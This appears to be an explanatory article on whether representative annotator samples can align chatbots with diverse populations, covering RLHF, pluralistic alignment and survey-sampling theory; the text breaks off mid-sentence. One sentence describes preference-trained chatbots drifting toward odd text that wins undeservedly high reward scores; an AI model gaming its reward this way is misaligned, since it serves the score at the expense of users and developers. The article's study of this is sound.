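# What Representative Training Data Can and Cannot Achieve for Aligning AI Models to Diverse Populations

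## How people's judgments train a model, and what reflecting a population could mean

Representative training data are judgments used to train an AI model, collected from people who resemble some population, such as a country's adults. Interest in such data comes from how developers build chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These run on large language models, which produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. A developer first trains the model on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. The model can then continue a document, but it makes a poor assistant, so the developer trains it further on people's judgments of which answers are better. These people are called annotators (or raters or labellers in some papers). Most are paid workers or volunteers, and developers seldom pick them to resemble a particular population.

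One obvious remedy is to train the model on judgments from a more representative group of people. Pollsters can describe a whole country from a sample of a thousand or so people, and a chatbot trained on the judgments of such a sample might reflect that country's values. That depends on how training uses the judgments and on what it means to reflect a population whose members disagree.

### From one person's choice to a trained chatbot

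Developers rely on people's choices because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls preference data a "proxy signal" for this reason. The method in the title (RLHF) works roughly as follows.

A model writes two candidate answers to a prompt, which is whatever a user typed, and an annotator picks the better one. This is the standard form in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review of the mathematics. The developer records the prompt, the two candidates and the choice, and a large collection of these records makes up the preference data. A record with only these items leaves out the annotator's reasons and any answer she would have liked more than both candidates.

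The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to give any answer a score. Training adjusts the reward model until the chosen answers tend to score higher than the rejected ones. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model for ranking things from paired comparisons. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

P(an annotator chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

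Equal scores mean an even split. If 60% of annotators choose A over B, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is about 0.4 (the natural logarithm of 60/40), and at 90% it is about 2.2. Disagreement among annotators therefore becomes a small gap, which is the same whether 40% of them firmly prefer B or all of them are slightly unsure.

In the last step, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the chatbot close to the reference model, which is the model before preference training. The penalty matters because the reward model's scores are reliable only for the kind of text that annotators compared, and training for high scores can push the chatbot toward odd text that gets undeservedly high scores. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this drift in a table of common errors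 in preference data, along with annotators' tendency to pick longer answers or fluent answers that are wrong.

Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chatbot directly on the pairs of chosen and rejected answers. The data is the same, so most questions about who the annotators are also apply to DPO.

People's choices are also no longer the only source of guidance in training. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write principles and a model judges candidate answers against them. Other developers use AI models as graders without a formal constitution. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that Anthropic's current document, *Claude's Constitution*, plays "a crucial role" in training. Anthropic still pays workers for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing, according to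 its June 2026 system card for the model Claude Sonnet 5. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, point out that automated grading moves important decisions away from the many people who supply data and towards the grading model and whoever writes its instructions. A representative group of annotators can affect only the part of training that still uses annotators, although the public can also have a say in the written principles.

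RLHF assumes that choices between pairs of answers can stand for human values, and that one model can represent many users once their preferences have been combined. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) states both assumptions explicitly. The second is easy enough to accept when users want roughly the same answer, but harder when they don't.

### The care-home question

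Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to move an ailing father into a care home. One answer starts from the user's own needs, such as their health, their job, and how much care they can give before they break down. Another starts from duty to family, and covers what a grown child owes a parent and how the father could stay at home. Facts can't settle which answer is right. Suppose a perfect poll of one country's adults finds that 60% prefer the needs-first answer and 40% the duty-first answer.

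*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways a chatbot could respond fairly to a split like this.

Overton pluralism means presenting the range of reasonable views. The name comes from the "Overton window", the political science term for the ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it, and they allow for further limits such as safety rules. On the care-home question, an Overton-pluralistic chatbot would set out both starting points in one reply. A view with 40% support clearly belongs in the window, but someone has to decide whether a view with 3% support does, because a poll doesn't set the cutoff.

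Steerable pluralism means answering faithfully from a stated perspective. If the user explains that in their family children look after their parents, the chatbot gives an answer that puts duty first, without slipping back into advice about self-care. Here too, somebody must decide which perspectives are acceptable. The chatbot may also stereotype people when the perspective is a broad label, such as a nationality.

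Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as the population would. Over many conversations, the chatbot would give the needs-first answer 60% of the time and the duty-first answer 40%.

A chatbot can manage any one of these and fail the other two, as three imaginary chatbots show.

| What the chatbot does with the care-home question | Overton | Steerable | Distributional |
|---|---|---|---|
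| Always sets out both starting points, even when the user asks for one perspective | Yes | No | No |
| Gives the needs-first answer by default, and a faithful duty-first answer on request | No | Yes | No |
| Picks one answer at random, needs-first 60% of the time, whatever the user requests | No | No | Yes |

The chatbot in the bottom row matches the poll exactly, but it would make a strange adviser, because two people in the same situation could get opposite advice by chance and neither would learn that the other answer existed. Sorensen and colleagues mostly intended distributional pluralism for other uses, such as simulating a population or testing a survey before running it. They also note that such a model would repeat a harmful opinion as often as people hold it, unless its designers ruled some answers out. Overton pluralism suits advice better, though it can produce false balance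 if the range of answers includes poorly supported views.

Ordinary preference training doesn't aim at any of the three. If annotators compare only the needs-first and duty-first answers, the majority's choice gets the higher score, and training pushes the chatbot towards it for every user, as far as the reference model allows. If the candidates include an answer that covers both views and annotators like it best, the same procedure can produce something close to Overton pluralism by accident.

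Each kind of pluralism also needs its own evidence. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, surveyed work public by 14 October 2026 and worked out what a researcher would have to show for each. For Overton pluralism, they separate coverage (the share of the views people support that appear in the answer) from validity (the share of the views in the answer that people support). If a chatbot answers the care-home question with the two views from the poll and two more that nobody holds, its coverage is 100% and its validity is 50%. If researchers didn't measure validity, a chatbot could look more pluralistic by making up opinions.

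When testing for steerable pluralism, a change in a chatbot's answers is not necessarily a correct change. Suppose 55% of the people in a region prefer the duty-first answer. A chatbot gives that answer 40% of the time by default and 95% of the time when a user mentions the region. It has moved from 15 percentage points below the region's figure to 40 points above it. Wu and Bodhwani therefore compare the distance from real people's answers before and after the instruction, and count only movement towards those answers. They also suggest including questions on which the groups barely differ, because a chatbot that invents a difference there is relying on a stereotype.

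For distributional pluralism, researchers often use the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. With two possible answers, it equals the difference in either answer's share. The distance can be small even when a model makes a serious error. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, a group splits 70%, 20% and 10% over three answers, while a model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The distance is only 0.1, but the model predicts that nobody will choose an answer that one person in ten chose.

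### Whose views the model should match

The 60% in the care-home case describes the adults of one country. The chatbot may have users in a hundred countries, and old and young people within that one country may disagree. So anyone who says that a model reflects people's views must also choose which people they mean. Wu and Bodhwani sort the possibilities into an aggregate population, a country or region, and a subgroup that shares a characteristic such as age or religion. One survey can supply a separate figure for each, and a model can match one figure while missing another.

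Their example has two groups of equal size and one question with two options. In the first group 80% of people prefer option A, and in the second 20% do. The model has them backwards: it gives option A 20% of the time for the first group and 80% of the time for the second. For the population as a whole, the share that prefers A is

½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.5

and for the model it is

½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.5

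The aggregate distance is zero, a perfect match, but the distance for each group is 0.6, so the model is badly wrong about every group. Wu and Bodhwani present this as a mathematical possibility and do not claim to have found such a model.

A full reversal requires a model that infers users' groups incorrectly. A milder mismatch can occur without that error. A model with no information about the user that chooses option A half the time for everybody also matches the aggregate, but it misses each group by 0.3. The same can happen with the care-home figures. If 80% of one half of the country and 40% of the other half prefer the needs-first answer, the national figure is 60%, and a chatbot that gives everyone a 60/40 mix is off by 20 points in both halves.

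Dividing respondents into smaller groups leaves fewer people in each, which makes the estimates less reliable. An estimate for women over 70 of one religion may rest on a handful of people.

Researchers have covered the possible combinations very unevenly. Wu and Bodhwani collected 70 works on pluralistic alignment and neighbouring topics. Only 29 of these stated both a kind of pluralism and a real human population to measure it against. Some did so for more than one combination, which gives 38 entries:

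| | Aggregate population | Country or region | Subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 |

The zero for steering towards an aggregate population is not very surprising, since people usually steer a model towards something more specific. The two zeros in the top row matter more, because they mean Wu and Bodhwani found no eligible work on whether a chatbot covers the views that people in a given country or subgroup regard as reasonable. This gap matters for questions like the care-home one, where the range of respectable answers probably varies from place to place. The counts depend on their search and their strict entry rules, so they describe this collection of papers better than the whole field.

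Researchers tend to put off choosing the population. Sorensen and colleagues ask what the target population would be for a general chatbot like ChatGPT, but don't answer. In *Position*, a paper on what AI researchers can learn from survey methods, Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) admit in a footnote that they gloss over whether "population" means the people who use a model or the people it affects. In the care-home case, that choice determines whether to ask only the adult children or their fathers as well.

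### The links between a population and a model's behaviour

Once somebody has named the population, its views affect the chatbot's behavior through several steps. A developer recruits the people it can reach, those people respond to a set of questions and candidate answers, and their responses are combined into a score or some other signal used to train the model. A fault at any step can spoil the result, however good the others are.

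Survey researchers have a framework for the first part of this process, called total survey error, whose development began in the 1940s. Groves and Lyberg (2010), in *Total survey error*, call it the central organising structure of their field. *The total survey error framework*, part of Bit by Bit, a textbook on social research in the digital age, distinguishes errors of representation, which concern who you talk to, from errors of measurement, which concern what you learn from them. A survey needs both a good sample and good questions, because even perfecting one can't make up for flaws in the other.

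Eckman and colleagues argued in 2024 that labelling data for AI involves both kinds of error. An annotator's screen looks much like a web survey, with something to read and a few options to click. In May 2026, two of them taught a short course at the conference of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) with Andrew Gordon of Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies. Their slides, *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026), match survey concepts to labelling. "Who responds?" becomes "Who labels?", a household list that leaves some out becomes a pool that lacks some annotators, and interviewer effects become annotator effects. The table below applies this to the care-home case and adds the links that come after the survey part.

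| Link | A fault in the care-home case | Survey counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Population | The developer never decides whether the fathers count | Definition of the target population |
| People reached | Adults who care for a parent at home have no time to label data | Error of representation |
| Questions and candidate answers | Both candidates start from the user's needs | Error of measurement (validity) |
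| Recorded responses | A tired annotator clicks on the longer answer | Error of measurement (response error) |
| Aggregation | A 60/40 split becomes a small gap between two scores | Weighting and estimation |
| Trained behaviour | The chatbot gives every user the needs-first answer | None, since a survey ends with its estimate |

Training datasets often collect judgments from only a few people. Ziems and colleagues report that Peking University hired 28 annotators for its preference dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. But a larger group can still be unrepresentative. More than 13,000 volunteers contributed to OpenAssistant Conversations, an open project, and 89.1% of its annotators identified as male, with a median age of 26. Survey researchers would distinguish variance from bias. Variance is random error, or how much the results would differ if someone repeated the exercise with new people. Bias is systematic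 error, which would remain in the average of all those repetitions. Going from 28 annotators to 13,000 greatly reduces variance, but it doesn't reduce bias if the 13,000 are mostly young men.

At the next link, a developer could recruit an ideal sample of the country and still learn nothing about the 40%. If both candidate answers start from the user's needs, people who believe in duty to family have to pick whichever they dislike less, and the data will record a preference for one kind of needs-first answer over another. Wu and Bodhwani write that a dataset can have diverse participants but allow them to express only a narrow range of opinions. According to the AAPOR course, choosing which items to label is a related problem that ordinary surveys don't have. If no prompt touches on ageing parents, the data won't include anyone's views on the subject.

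What counts as an error in a recorded response depends on whether the true answer is a fact about the person responding or about the item being judged. When a survey asks how many hours of television someone watched last week, the answer is a fact about that person, but when a developer asks whether a photo contains a bicycle, it is a fact about the photo. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) starts with the second kind and treats each label as the item's true label plus error from three sources: the item's difficulty, the annotator's lasting tendencies, and passing circumstances such as fatigue. In this version, annotators who keep choosing the duty-first answer to the care-home question are consistently wrong, and a careful developer would correct for them. The paper also gives a second version, in which each annotator has a true answer of their own, so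 the same steady leaning towards duty is what the developer wanted to measure. Chew and colleagues built a test of which version fits a given task better and tried it on a dataset where annotators judge whether one sentence follows from another. Advice about a parent is a rather different task, and the second version seems more natural there.

Preference data and surveys differ in the last two links. A survey puts the same question to everyone in the sample to estimate a share, such as the 60%. Developers mostly want the model to learn a pattern it can apply to prompts no annotator saw, so they assign only a few annotators to each item. According to the AAPOR course, large labelling projects typically collect around three labels per item. If three people drawn at random from the country in the care-home case each choose an answer, the duty-first answer wins a majority about 35% of the time,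 even though only 40% of people prefer it. Eckman and colleagues accept that three people can't represent a country on any single prompt, and ask only that the population's views come through across all the items taken together.

The trained behaviour therefore depends on how the model generalises. Nobody in the sample read this user's message about this father, so the model has to generalise from thousands of choices about other things. A well-drawn sample doesn't guarantee that it will do this well.

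## What a representative sample is

When a developer asks for a representative sample of annotators, "representative" can mean several things, and each leads to a different dataset. In four papers published in 1979 and 1980, the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller identified six senses of the word in everyday writing, science and statistics. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, applied these senses to AI and counted how often they appear in papers that introduce new datasets.

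### Six senses of one word

Writers sometimes call data "representative" only as praise, without giving any reason to believe it. Any preference dataset can be representative in this sense, including one a developer collected from a dozen colleagues, so the label supports no inference. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard found an example in the documentation of a 2021 dataset of questions whose answers change over time. Its creators had sampled from long Wikipedia passages and on that basis called the data "representative of all the possible temporal-sensitive information".

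A far more demanding sense is the absence of selective forces, which means that nothing about people, including their opinions, makes some of them more likely than others to enter the sample. A preference dataset would qualify if a developer drew 1,000 names at random from a complete list of a country's adults and all 1,000 agreed to compare answers. The developer could then estimate what share of adults prefer the needs-first answer to the care-home question, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. It could do the same for questions that nobody had thought of when the names were drawn. The sample could still include too many men by chance. An opt-in panel, a pool of people who signed up to answer surveys or label data, doesn't meet this standard because its members selected themselves.

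In the miniature sense, a sample is representative if every relevant group has the same share in it as in the population. If 51% of a country's adults are women and 22% are over 65, the same must be true of the annotators. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace this idea to the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiær, who proposed sampling to the International Statistical Institute in 1895 and compared a sample to a small barrel with the same contents as a large one. A complete miniature would have to match the population on every characteristic and every combination of characteristics. Six age bands, two sexes, ten regions, four levels of education and six religious groups already make 2,880 combinations, so 1,000 annotators would leave most of them empty. Someone therefore has to choose which characteristics to match, and *Sampling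 in Software Engineering Research* (2020) warns that a sample can be representative on one measure and not on another. A match on age and sex only reproduces what the census had already established. It supports a conclusion about opinions only if the sample also matches the population on everything else that affects them.

A typical case is one close to the average of its group, or one that people regard as a good example of it. A developer could build a sample that is representative in this sense by hiring one annotator per region, each of middling age, income and education. Their choices might illustrate a common point of view, but not how much people differ. If the typical adult prefers the needs-first answer, a dataset of typical adults contains none of the 40% who don't. People's ideals can also influence what they count as typical. Chasalow and Levy discuss *Middletown*, a 1929 study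 of Muncie, Indiana, by Helen and Robert Lynd, who wanted a city "as representative as possible of contemporary American life". The Lynds also wanted a city with few Black or foreign-born residents, which they admitted was unusual for an American industrial city, and they left Black pupils' answers out of a table of schoolchildren's opinions.

Coverage requires at least one member from every relevant part of the population, but the parts don't have to appear in proportion to their size. A dataset with 20 annotators from each of 50 countries would cover those countries, though Iceland would count as much as India. Such data can show that a view exists, so coverage is the natural sense of "representative" for Overton pluralism, where a chatbot presents the range of views people support. The data can't show how common a view is across all 50 countries, which distributional pluralism requires.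 Including a group also doesn't guarantee that all its views appear. If 3% of a country's people hold some view, a random sample of 20 will miss it 54% of the time.

In the sixth sense, "representative sample" is a placeholder for a description of the sampling method. The writer uses the term and then explains how they obtained the sample, for instance by drawing adults at random from a register within each region and recording who refused. Readers can then draw whatever conclusions the method supports. According to Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, Kruskal and Mosteller recommended this use.

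### Random and purposive selection

The absence of selective forces is associated with random selection, which leaves the choice of people to chance, and the miniature with purposive selection, in which a researcher chooses people so that the sample resembles the population. Kiær wanted samples to be both free of selective forces and miniatures of the population, as Zhao (2020) points out in *Sample representation in the social sciences*. A 1926 report for the International Statistical Institute recommended both methods equally, but Neyman (1934) argued in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* that they were not equivalent.

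His main evidence came from Italy. The statisticians Gini and Galvani wanted to keep part of the 1921 census records before the originals were destroyed, so that later researchers could use them for unforeseen purposes. They chose 29 of Italy's 214 districts so that the averages of seven characteristics, including the birth rate, were close to the national averages. But the averages of other characteristics often matched poorly, and the spread of values around the averages matched worse still, even for the seven characteristics used to choose the districts.

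Purposive selection works if the quantity a researcher wants to estimate is related to the matched characteristics in a known way. Researchers usually assumed this relationship was linear. When Neyman plotted average income against the birth rate for the Italian districts, the relationship was far from linear. Discovering this required extensive income data, which the sample was supposed to make unnecessary.

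The Italian failure isn't a clean test of matching, however, because the sample also had very few units. *The Second Controversy*, an account of this dispute, explains that matching on seven variables was so difficult that Gini and Galvani used large districts instead of the country's 8,354 communes. This left them with 29 units when they might have had 1,200 or 1,300. Neyman also criticized the small number of units, comparing Gini and Galvani to a gambler who stakes £100 on one bet.

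Neyman recommended stratified random sampling, in which researchers divide the population into groups, called strata, and draw at random within each. They can use what they know about the groups but can't pick the individuals. He also applied the word "representative" to the method rather than the sample. A representative method lets the researcher calculate a range for the unknown figure from any sample it produces. Those ranges miss the true figure no more often than a rate fixed in advance, such as 5%, "whatever the unknown properties of the population". Any one sample may still be badly wrong. On this definition, nobody can tell whether a sample is representative by inspecting it, because that depends on how it was drawn.

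### A perfect miniature with the wrong opinions

A developer who orders 1,000 annotators from an online panel, balanced by age and sex, gets a quota sample. This is a form of purposive selection in which the recruiter sets a target for each group and accepts people until the group is full, with no control over who turns up within each group.

In the care-home case, suppose that a quarter of the adults of every age and sex look after a relative. Of these carers 30% prefer the needs-first answer, and of everyone else 70% do. The national share is then

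0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.60

Carers have little time for online work, so they make up only 5% of the panel at every age and in both sexes. However exactly the recruiter fills the quotas, the expected share among the annotators is

0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.68

The sample matches the population exactly by age and sex, but its result on the one question the developer asked is off by 8 points. Recruiting ten thousand annotators from the same panel would make the estimate more precise without removing that error. A quota for carers would correct it if carers on the panel think like other carers, but the developer would first have to suspect that being a carer affects people's answers.

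George Gallup's early opinion polls relied on quotas. Chasalow and Levy cite the historian Sarah Igo, who suggests that these polls included too few women, African Americans, immigrants and people on lower incomes, partly because these groups didn't fit the pollsters' idea of a likely voter. In 1948 the polls wrongly predicted that Thomas Dewey would beat Harry Truman in the US presidential election. Bit by Bit's *Who to ask* lists that forecast among the failures that gave non-random samples their terrible reputation.

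Matching still has defenders, because random selection seldom works as planned with people, many of whom refuse to take part. Zhao objects that relying entirely on the theory of random selection leaves researchers without guidance when the random draw fails, and that they then tend to settle for whoever is convenient. She prefers an approach that the statistician Richard Royall developed from the late 1960s. Royall and a colleague showed that if a sample has the same averages as the population on every variable that affects the outcome, many estimates remain sound even when the researcher is wrong about the shape of the relationship between those variables and the outcome. *Sample survey theory and methods*, a history of the field, also notes that Neyman proved only that stratified random sampling was better than balanced sampling as people practised it at the time. But matching on every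 relevant variable is difficult, and in the care-home case the developer overlooked one of them, caring.

### True proportions or enough of everyone

A survey that estimates a national figure usually includes groups in their true proportions. But machine learning researchers often want a model that predicts well for every kind of person, so they collect extra data on rare groups (oversampling).

In a hypothetical country, 2% of adults belong to a religious minority. The needs-first answer is preferred by 11% of the minority and 61% of the majority, so the national share is 60%. A developer can afford 1,000 annotators and selects them at random within each group.

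| | In proportion | Minority oversampled |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators from the minority | 20 | 200 |
| Annotators from the majority | 980 | 800 |
| Rough margin of error for the minority's share | ±14 points | ±4 points |
| Expected national share, without weights | 60% | 51% |

The proportional sample gives the right national figure but can hardly measure the minority's view. The oversampled one measures that view fairly well, but its unweighted national figure is 9 points too low. Counting each minority annotator as 0.1 of a person and each majority annotator as 1.225 returns the estimate to 60%, with some loss of accuracy. Weighting can't improve the proportional sample's measurement of the minority's view, because it adds no information about the 180 minority members who weren't asked.

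Even a national survey may sample groups out of proportion to their size. Neyman showed that the most accurate overall estimate comes from sampling each group in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its answers, a measure of how much they vary. Members of this minority mostly agree, so his rule would give them 13 of the 1,000 places instead of 20. This makes the national estimate slightly more accurate and the minority's own figure even less reliable.

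Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard tested both ideals on US census data by training models to predict income from characteristics such as age, education and race. They trained one model on a miniature of California's workers, matched by age, sex and race, and another on a coverage sample of the same size (31,306 people) that favoured unusual combinations of characteristics. On other Californians, the miniature model did almost as well as one trained on five times as much data, and the coverage model's average squared error was about 5% higher. Outside California, the coverage model did better in 41 of 50 places (the other 49 states and Puerto Rico). When the researchers adjusted for actual income, the coverage model's predictions also depended less on whether someone was White or Native American. A second way of sampling for coverage was only about 1% worse in California, so the loss of accuracy depends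 on the sampling technique.

This result doesn't carry over directly to preference data. The income model had each person's race and age as inputs, so extra data about a rare group mainly improved its predictions for that group. A standard preference record contains nothing about the annotator, so the reward model must fit a single gap between the two scores to everyone's choices. That gap is about 0.4 with the proportional sample and about 0.04, nearly a tie, with the unweighted oversample. The minority gains little from this change because the chatbot has not learned when a duty-first answer would suit its members. To benefit from oversampling, a developer has to record each annotator's group and use it in training.

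Researchers call both kinds of sample representative. Chasalow and Levy point out that "representation bias" can mean that a sample is out of proportion to the population, or that a model serves a small group badly even though the group's share of the data is correct. Some researchers call a sample representative when it has equal numbers from every group, which in this example would mean 500 annotators from the 2% minority.

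### What AI researchers mean by it

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard read 140 papers from 2021 to find out which senses researchers rely on. Of these, 108 introduced datasets at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and 32 came from ICCV, a computer vision conference. A paper could use several senses.

| Sense | NeurIPS (108 papers) | ICCV (32 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported praise | 10 | 2 |
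| Selective forces, absent or present | 41 | 7 |
| Miniature | 15 | 10 |
| Typical cases | 14 | 4 |
| Coverage | 66 | 27 |
| Reference to a sampling method | 108 | 30 |

Coverage is far more common than the miniature at both conferences. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard suspect that a popular documentation template contributed, since its question about whether a sample is representative gives "geographic coverage" as an example. Most of the papers in the row for selective forces mentioned such forces to admit that their data were not representative. One team, for example, explained that its volunteers came from its own university and were mostly young and White or Asian. Nearly every paper described how its data were gathered, but describing a convenience sample clearly does not make it a sample of any wider population.

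Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard also added a sense of "representative" that Kruskal and Mosteller hadn't listed, artificial data made to imitate real data, and found it in 23 of the papers. The survey predates ChatGPT, and its datasets range from photographs of animals to recordings of mosquitoes, so the counts describe general habits in the field rather than preference data in particular. A developer who chose annotators according to those habits would aim for variety and pay less attention to proportions.

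### Resembling people and speaking for them

Outside statistics, a representative is someone who stands for others, such as a member of parliament. Chasalow and Levy argue that the statistical and political meanings blend easily because likeness matters in both. A sample should resemble the population, and many people feel that a parliament should too. But politicians may also count as representatives because they were elected, have expertise or can be voted out, and none of these reasons applies to a sample.

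Gallup took advantage of the overlap by describing his polls as a "sampling referendum" that would restore the voice of the common man. Polling also served businesses, newspapers and political parties, and the people in his samples had no control over what anyone did with their answers. Annotators are in much the same position. A thousand of them might match a country on every characteristic that matters and still have no way to object to the questions or to the resulting chatbot. Whether their likeness to the public gives their judgments any authority is a political question that good sampling can't settle.

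Some projects need people with good judgement more than people who resemble the population, as an older case shows. In 1862 a farming magazine asked readers in every town to select a man of good judgement to estimate the local crops, and the US Department of Agriculture soon adopted the method. It worked because these men were better at estimating than their neighbours. In the 1920s, after problems with accuracy, the department began asking farmers only about their own farms. It then mattered whether those farmers resembled the rest, and the department eventually turned to probability sampling, in which every farm has a known chance of selection. This improved accuracy but ended the long relationships with volunteers. A developer who needs to know whether a medical answer is correct should likewise look for expert judges. Resemblance to the population matters much more for the care-home question,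 where annotators report their own values.

### Whether to keep the word

Zhao reports that some researchers would drop the idea of a representative sample and speak only of random selection. Their case follows from Neyman's definition. The guarantees of sampling theory apply to the procedure, so calling a particular sample representative makes a claim that nobody can check without already knowing the opinions the sample is meant to measure. More exact terms are also available, such as "probability sample" or "stratified sample with proportional allocation". Bit by Bit takes a similar position for a different reason. It argues that because most real samples are imperfect, it is more useful to ask how the data were produced and how to correct the resulting biases.

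The reply is that people still need a word for what random selection is meant to achieve. When half of those selected refuse to take part, a researcher still has to judge whether one flawed sample suits the purpose better than another. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard would keep the idea but make writers choose between measurable versions of it, such as a match with the population's distribution or coverage of its variety. Chasalow and Levy conclude that "representative" is rarely enough on its own. For preference data, keeping the word and specifying its meaning seems better than banning it, because very few developers have a random sample of anyone, and a ban would not help them compare the samples they can get. Anyone who calls a dataset representative then has to answer four questions.

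- Of whom? The adults of a country, the users of a chatbot and the English-speaking members of an online panel are three populations, and a developer may have sampled the panel while claiming to describe the country.
- On which characteristics? Even careful survey teams disagree about this. Zhao compares three national mental health surveys. The American team adjusted its sample for seven characteristics, including race and education, the German team for four, including employment, and the Australian team for none. The teams gave little explanation for their choices.
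- In which sense? A dataset with 20 people from each of 50 countries may be an excellent coverage sample and a hopeless miniature.
- For which estimand, meaning the exact quantity that somebody wants to estimate? With 20 minority members among 1,000 annotators, a developer can estimate the share of the country that prefers the needs-first answer to within about 3 points, but can barely estimate the same share for the minority.

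## People who are missing from the data

The online panel in the care-home example had too few carers, and quotas for age and sex did not reveal this. Preference data can miss other groups too, and people are left out at different stages.

Some people never get a chance to take part because they aren't in the frame, the list or pool that researchers recruit from. Survey researchers call this undercoverage. A developer who recruits English-speaking annotators on Prolific can't reach adults who speak no English or have no internet connection, and higher pay won't change that. Other people are in the frame but refuse, ignore the invitation or give up early (unit nonresponse). Better pay or a shorter task may persuade some of them. Others take part but skip particular questions (item nonresponse). For example, an annotator might compare forty pairs of answers and press "not applicable" on the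 one about ageing parents because both answers offend her. The developer still has a record of who skipped the question and how she answered the others.

Most people now refuse to take part in even the best surveys. *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* (Enns and Marshall, 2026) puts response rates for the most rigorous US probability samples at about 1.6% to 3.4%, compared with 36% for telephone surveys in the 1990s. Enns and Marshall both work for Verasight, which runs surveys with and without random selection. A developer who paid for a random sample of annotators would therefore still hear from only two or three of every hundred people selected.

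### When an absence matters

Missing people don't distort an average if they would have answered like the people who took part. Selection is ignorable when this is true within groups defined by characteristics the researcher knows. If carers on the panel think like other carers, selection is ignorable for a developer who recorded which annotators were carers, but not for one who recorded only their age and sex.

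Whether weighting can repair the data depends on this distinction. Enns and Marshall give an example in which weighting increases the error. People with less education are less likely to answer a political survey, and those who do answer are unusually interested in politics. If a pollster counts them more heavily to correct the education figures, the survey overestimates political interest even more.

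Even a survey with a high response rate can underrepresent some groups. Enns and Marshall cite a 2026 analysis of the 2020 American National Election Study, which drew a random sample and had a response rate of 36.7%. Trump supporters were less likely to respond, and those who did were less likely to finish.

Something similar could happen with the care-home question. Suppose 10% of adults who prefer the needs-first answer are willing to label data, but only 8% of those who prefer the duty-first answer are, perhaps because they dislike discussing family matters with a machine. Suppose also that the same gap exists at every age, in both sexes, and among carers and non-carers. Whether people label data then depends on which answer they prefer, and the developer cannot correct for this using anything it knows about the annotators.

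### From a small correlation to a large error

*Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) derives an exact formula for the error that such selection causes.

Each adult in the population has two numbers, R and G. R is 1 if the data contain that person's answer and 0 if not. G is 1 if the person prefers the needs-first answer and 0 if not. The average of R is f, the share of the population whose answers the developer has recorded.

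The needs-first share in the data is the number of recorded needs-first answers divided by the number of recorded answers. Dividing both by the size of the population gives

share in the data = average(R × G) / f

Subtracting the true share, which is the average of G, gives the error:

error = [average(R × G) − f × average(G)] / f

The expression in square brackets is the covariance of R and G, which equals their correlation, ρ, times the standard deviation of each. R is always 0 or 1, so its standard deviation is √(f(1−f)). With σ for the standard deviation of G,

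error = ρ × √(f(1−f)) × σ / f = ρ × √((1−f)/f) × σ

The first factor is the correlation between whether people take part and how they would answer, which Meng treats as the quality of the data. The second depends on the share of the population in the data, and the third on how much people's answers vary. The formula follows from algebra alone, so it holds for any sample, including random samples and opt-in panels, provided that the recorded answers are people's real ones.

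If everyone willing to label data in the care-home case does so, the data contain 10% of the 60% and 8% of the 40%, which is 9.2% of all adults. The needs-first share among them is 6 / 9.2, or 65.2%, so the error is 5.2 points. In Meng's terms,

0.034 × 3.14 × 0.49 = 0.052

A correlation of 0.034 is one that most researchers would dismiss as negligible.

Random selection works because it makes the correlation far smaller still. The correlation then averages zero and is typically about 1/√N in size, where N is the number of people in the population. For the roughly 140 million people who voted in the 2016 US presidential election, that is less than 0.0001. Because the correlation shrinks as the population grows, a random sample of 1,000 describes a large country about as well as a small one. When people select themselves, the correlation doesn't necessarily shrink. If it stays the same as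 the population grows, the error, relative to that of a random sample of the same size, grows in proportion to √N. Meng calls this the Law of Large Populations.

His main example is the 2016 election. Using a large academic survey and the official results, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between answering the survey and planning to vote for Donald Trump. He then asked what that correlation would do to a dataset containing 1% of all eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. If about half of them support Trump, the error is

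0.005 × √99 × 0.5 ≈ 0.025

The 2.3 million answers are about as accurate as a simple random sample of 400 people, which also has a typical error of 2.5 points. A small difference in response rates is enough to cause this, with 0.95% of Trump's supporters responding and 1.05% of everyone else.

Meng's correlation is hard to interpret on its own because it also depends on the number of people in the data. If a developer in a country of 50 million adults hires 1,000 of those willing to label data, the correlation falls to about 0.0005, but the expected error is still 5.2 points. The ratio between the two camps' participation rates, here 10 to 8, is easier to work with because it determines the error for any given split of opinion.

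To express the damage as an effective sample size, compare average squared errors. For a random sample of m people, the average squared error is 0.24 / m, since 0.24 is the variance of the answers (0.6 × 0.4). The squared bias in the care-home data is 0.052², or about 0.0027. These are equal when m is about 88, and hiring more annotators can't take the developer past that ceiling:

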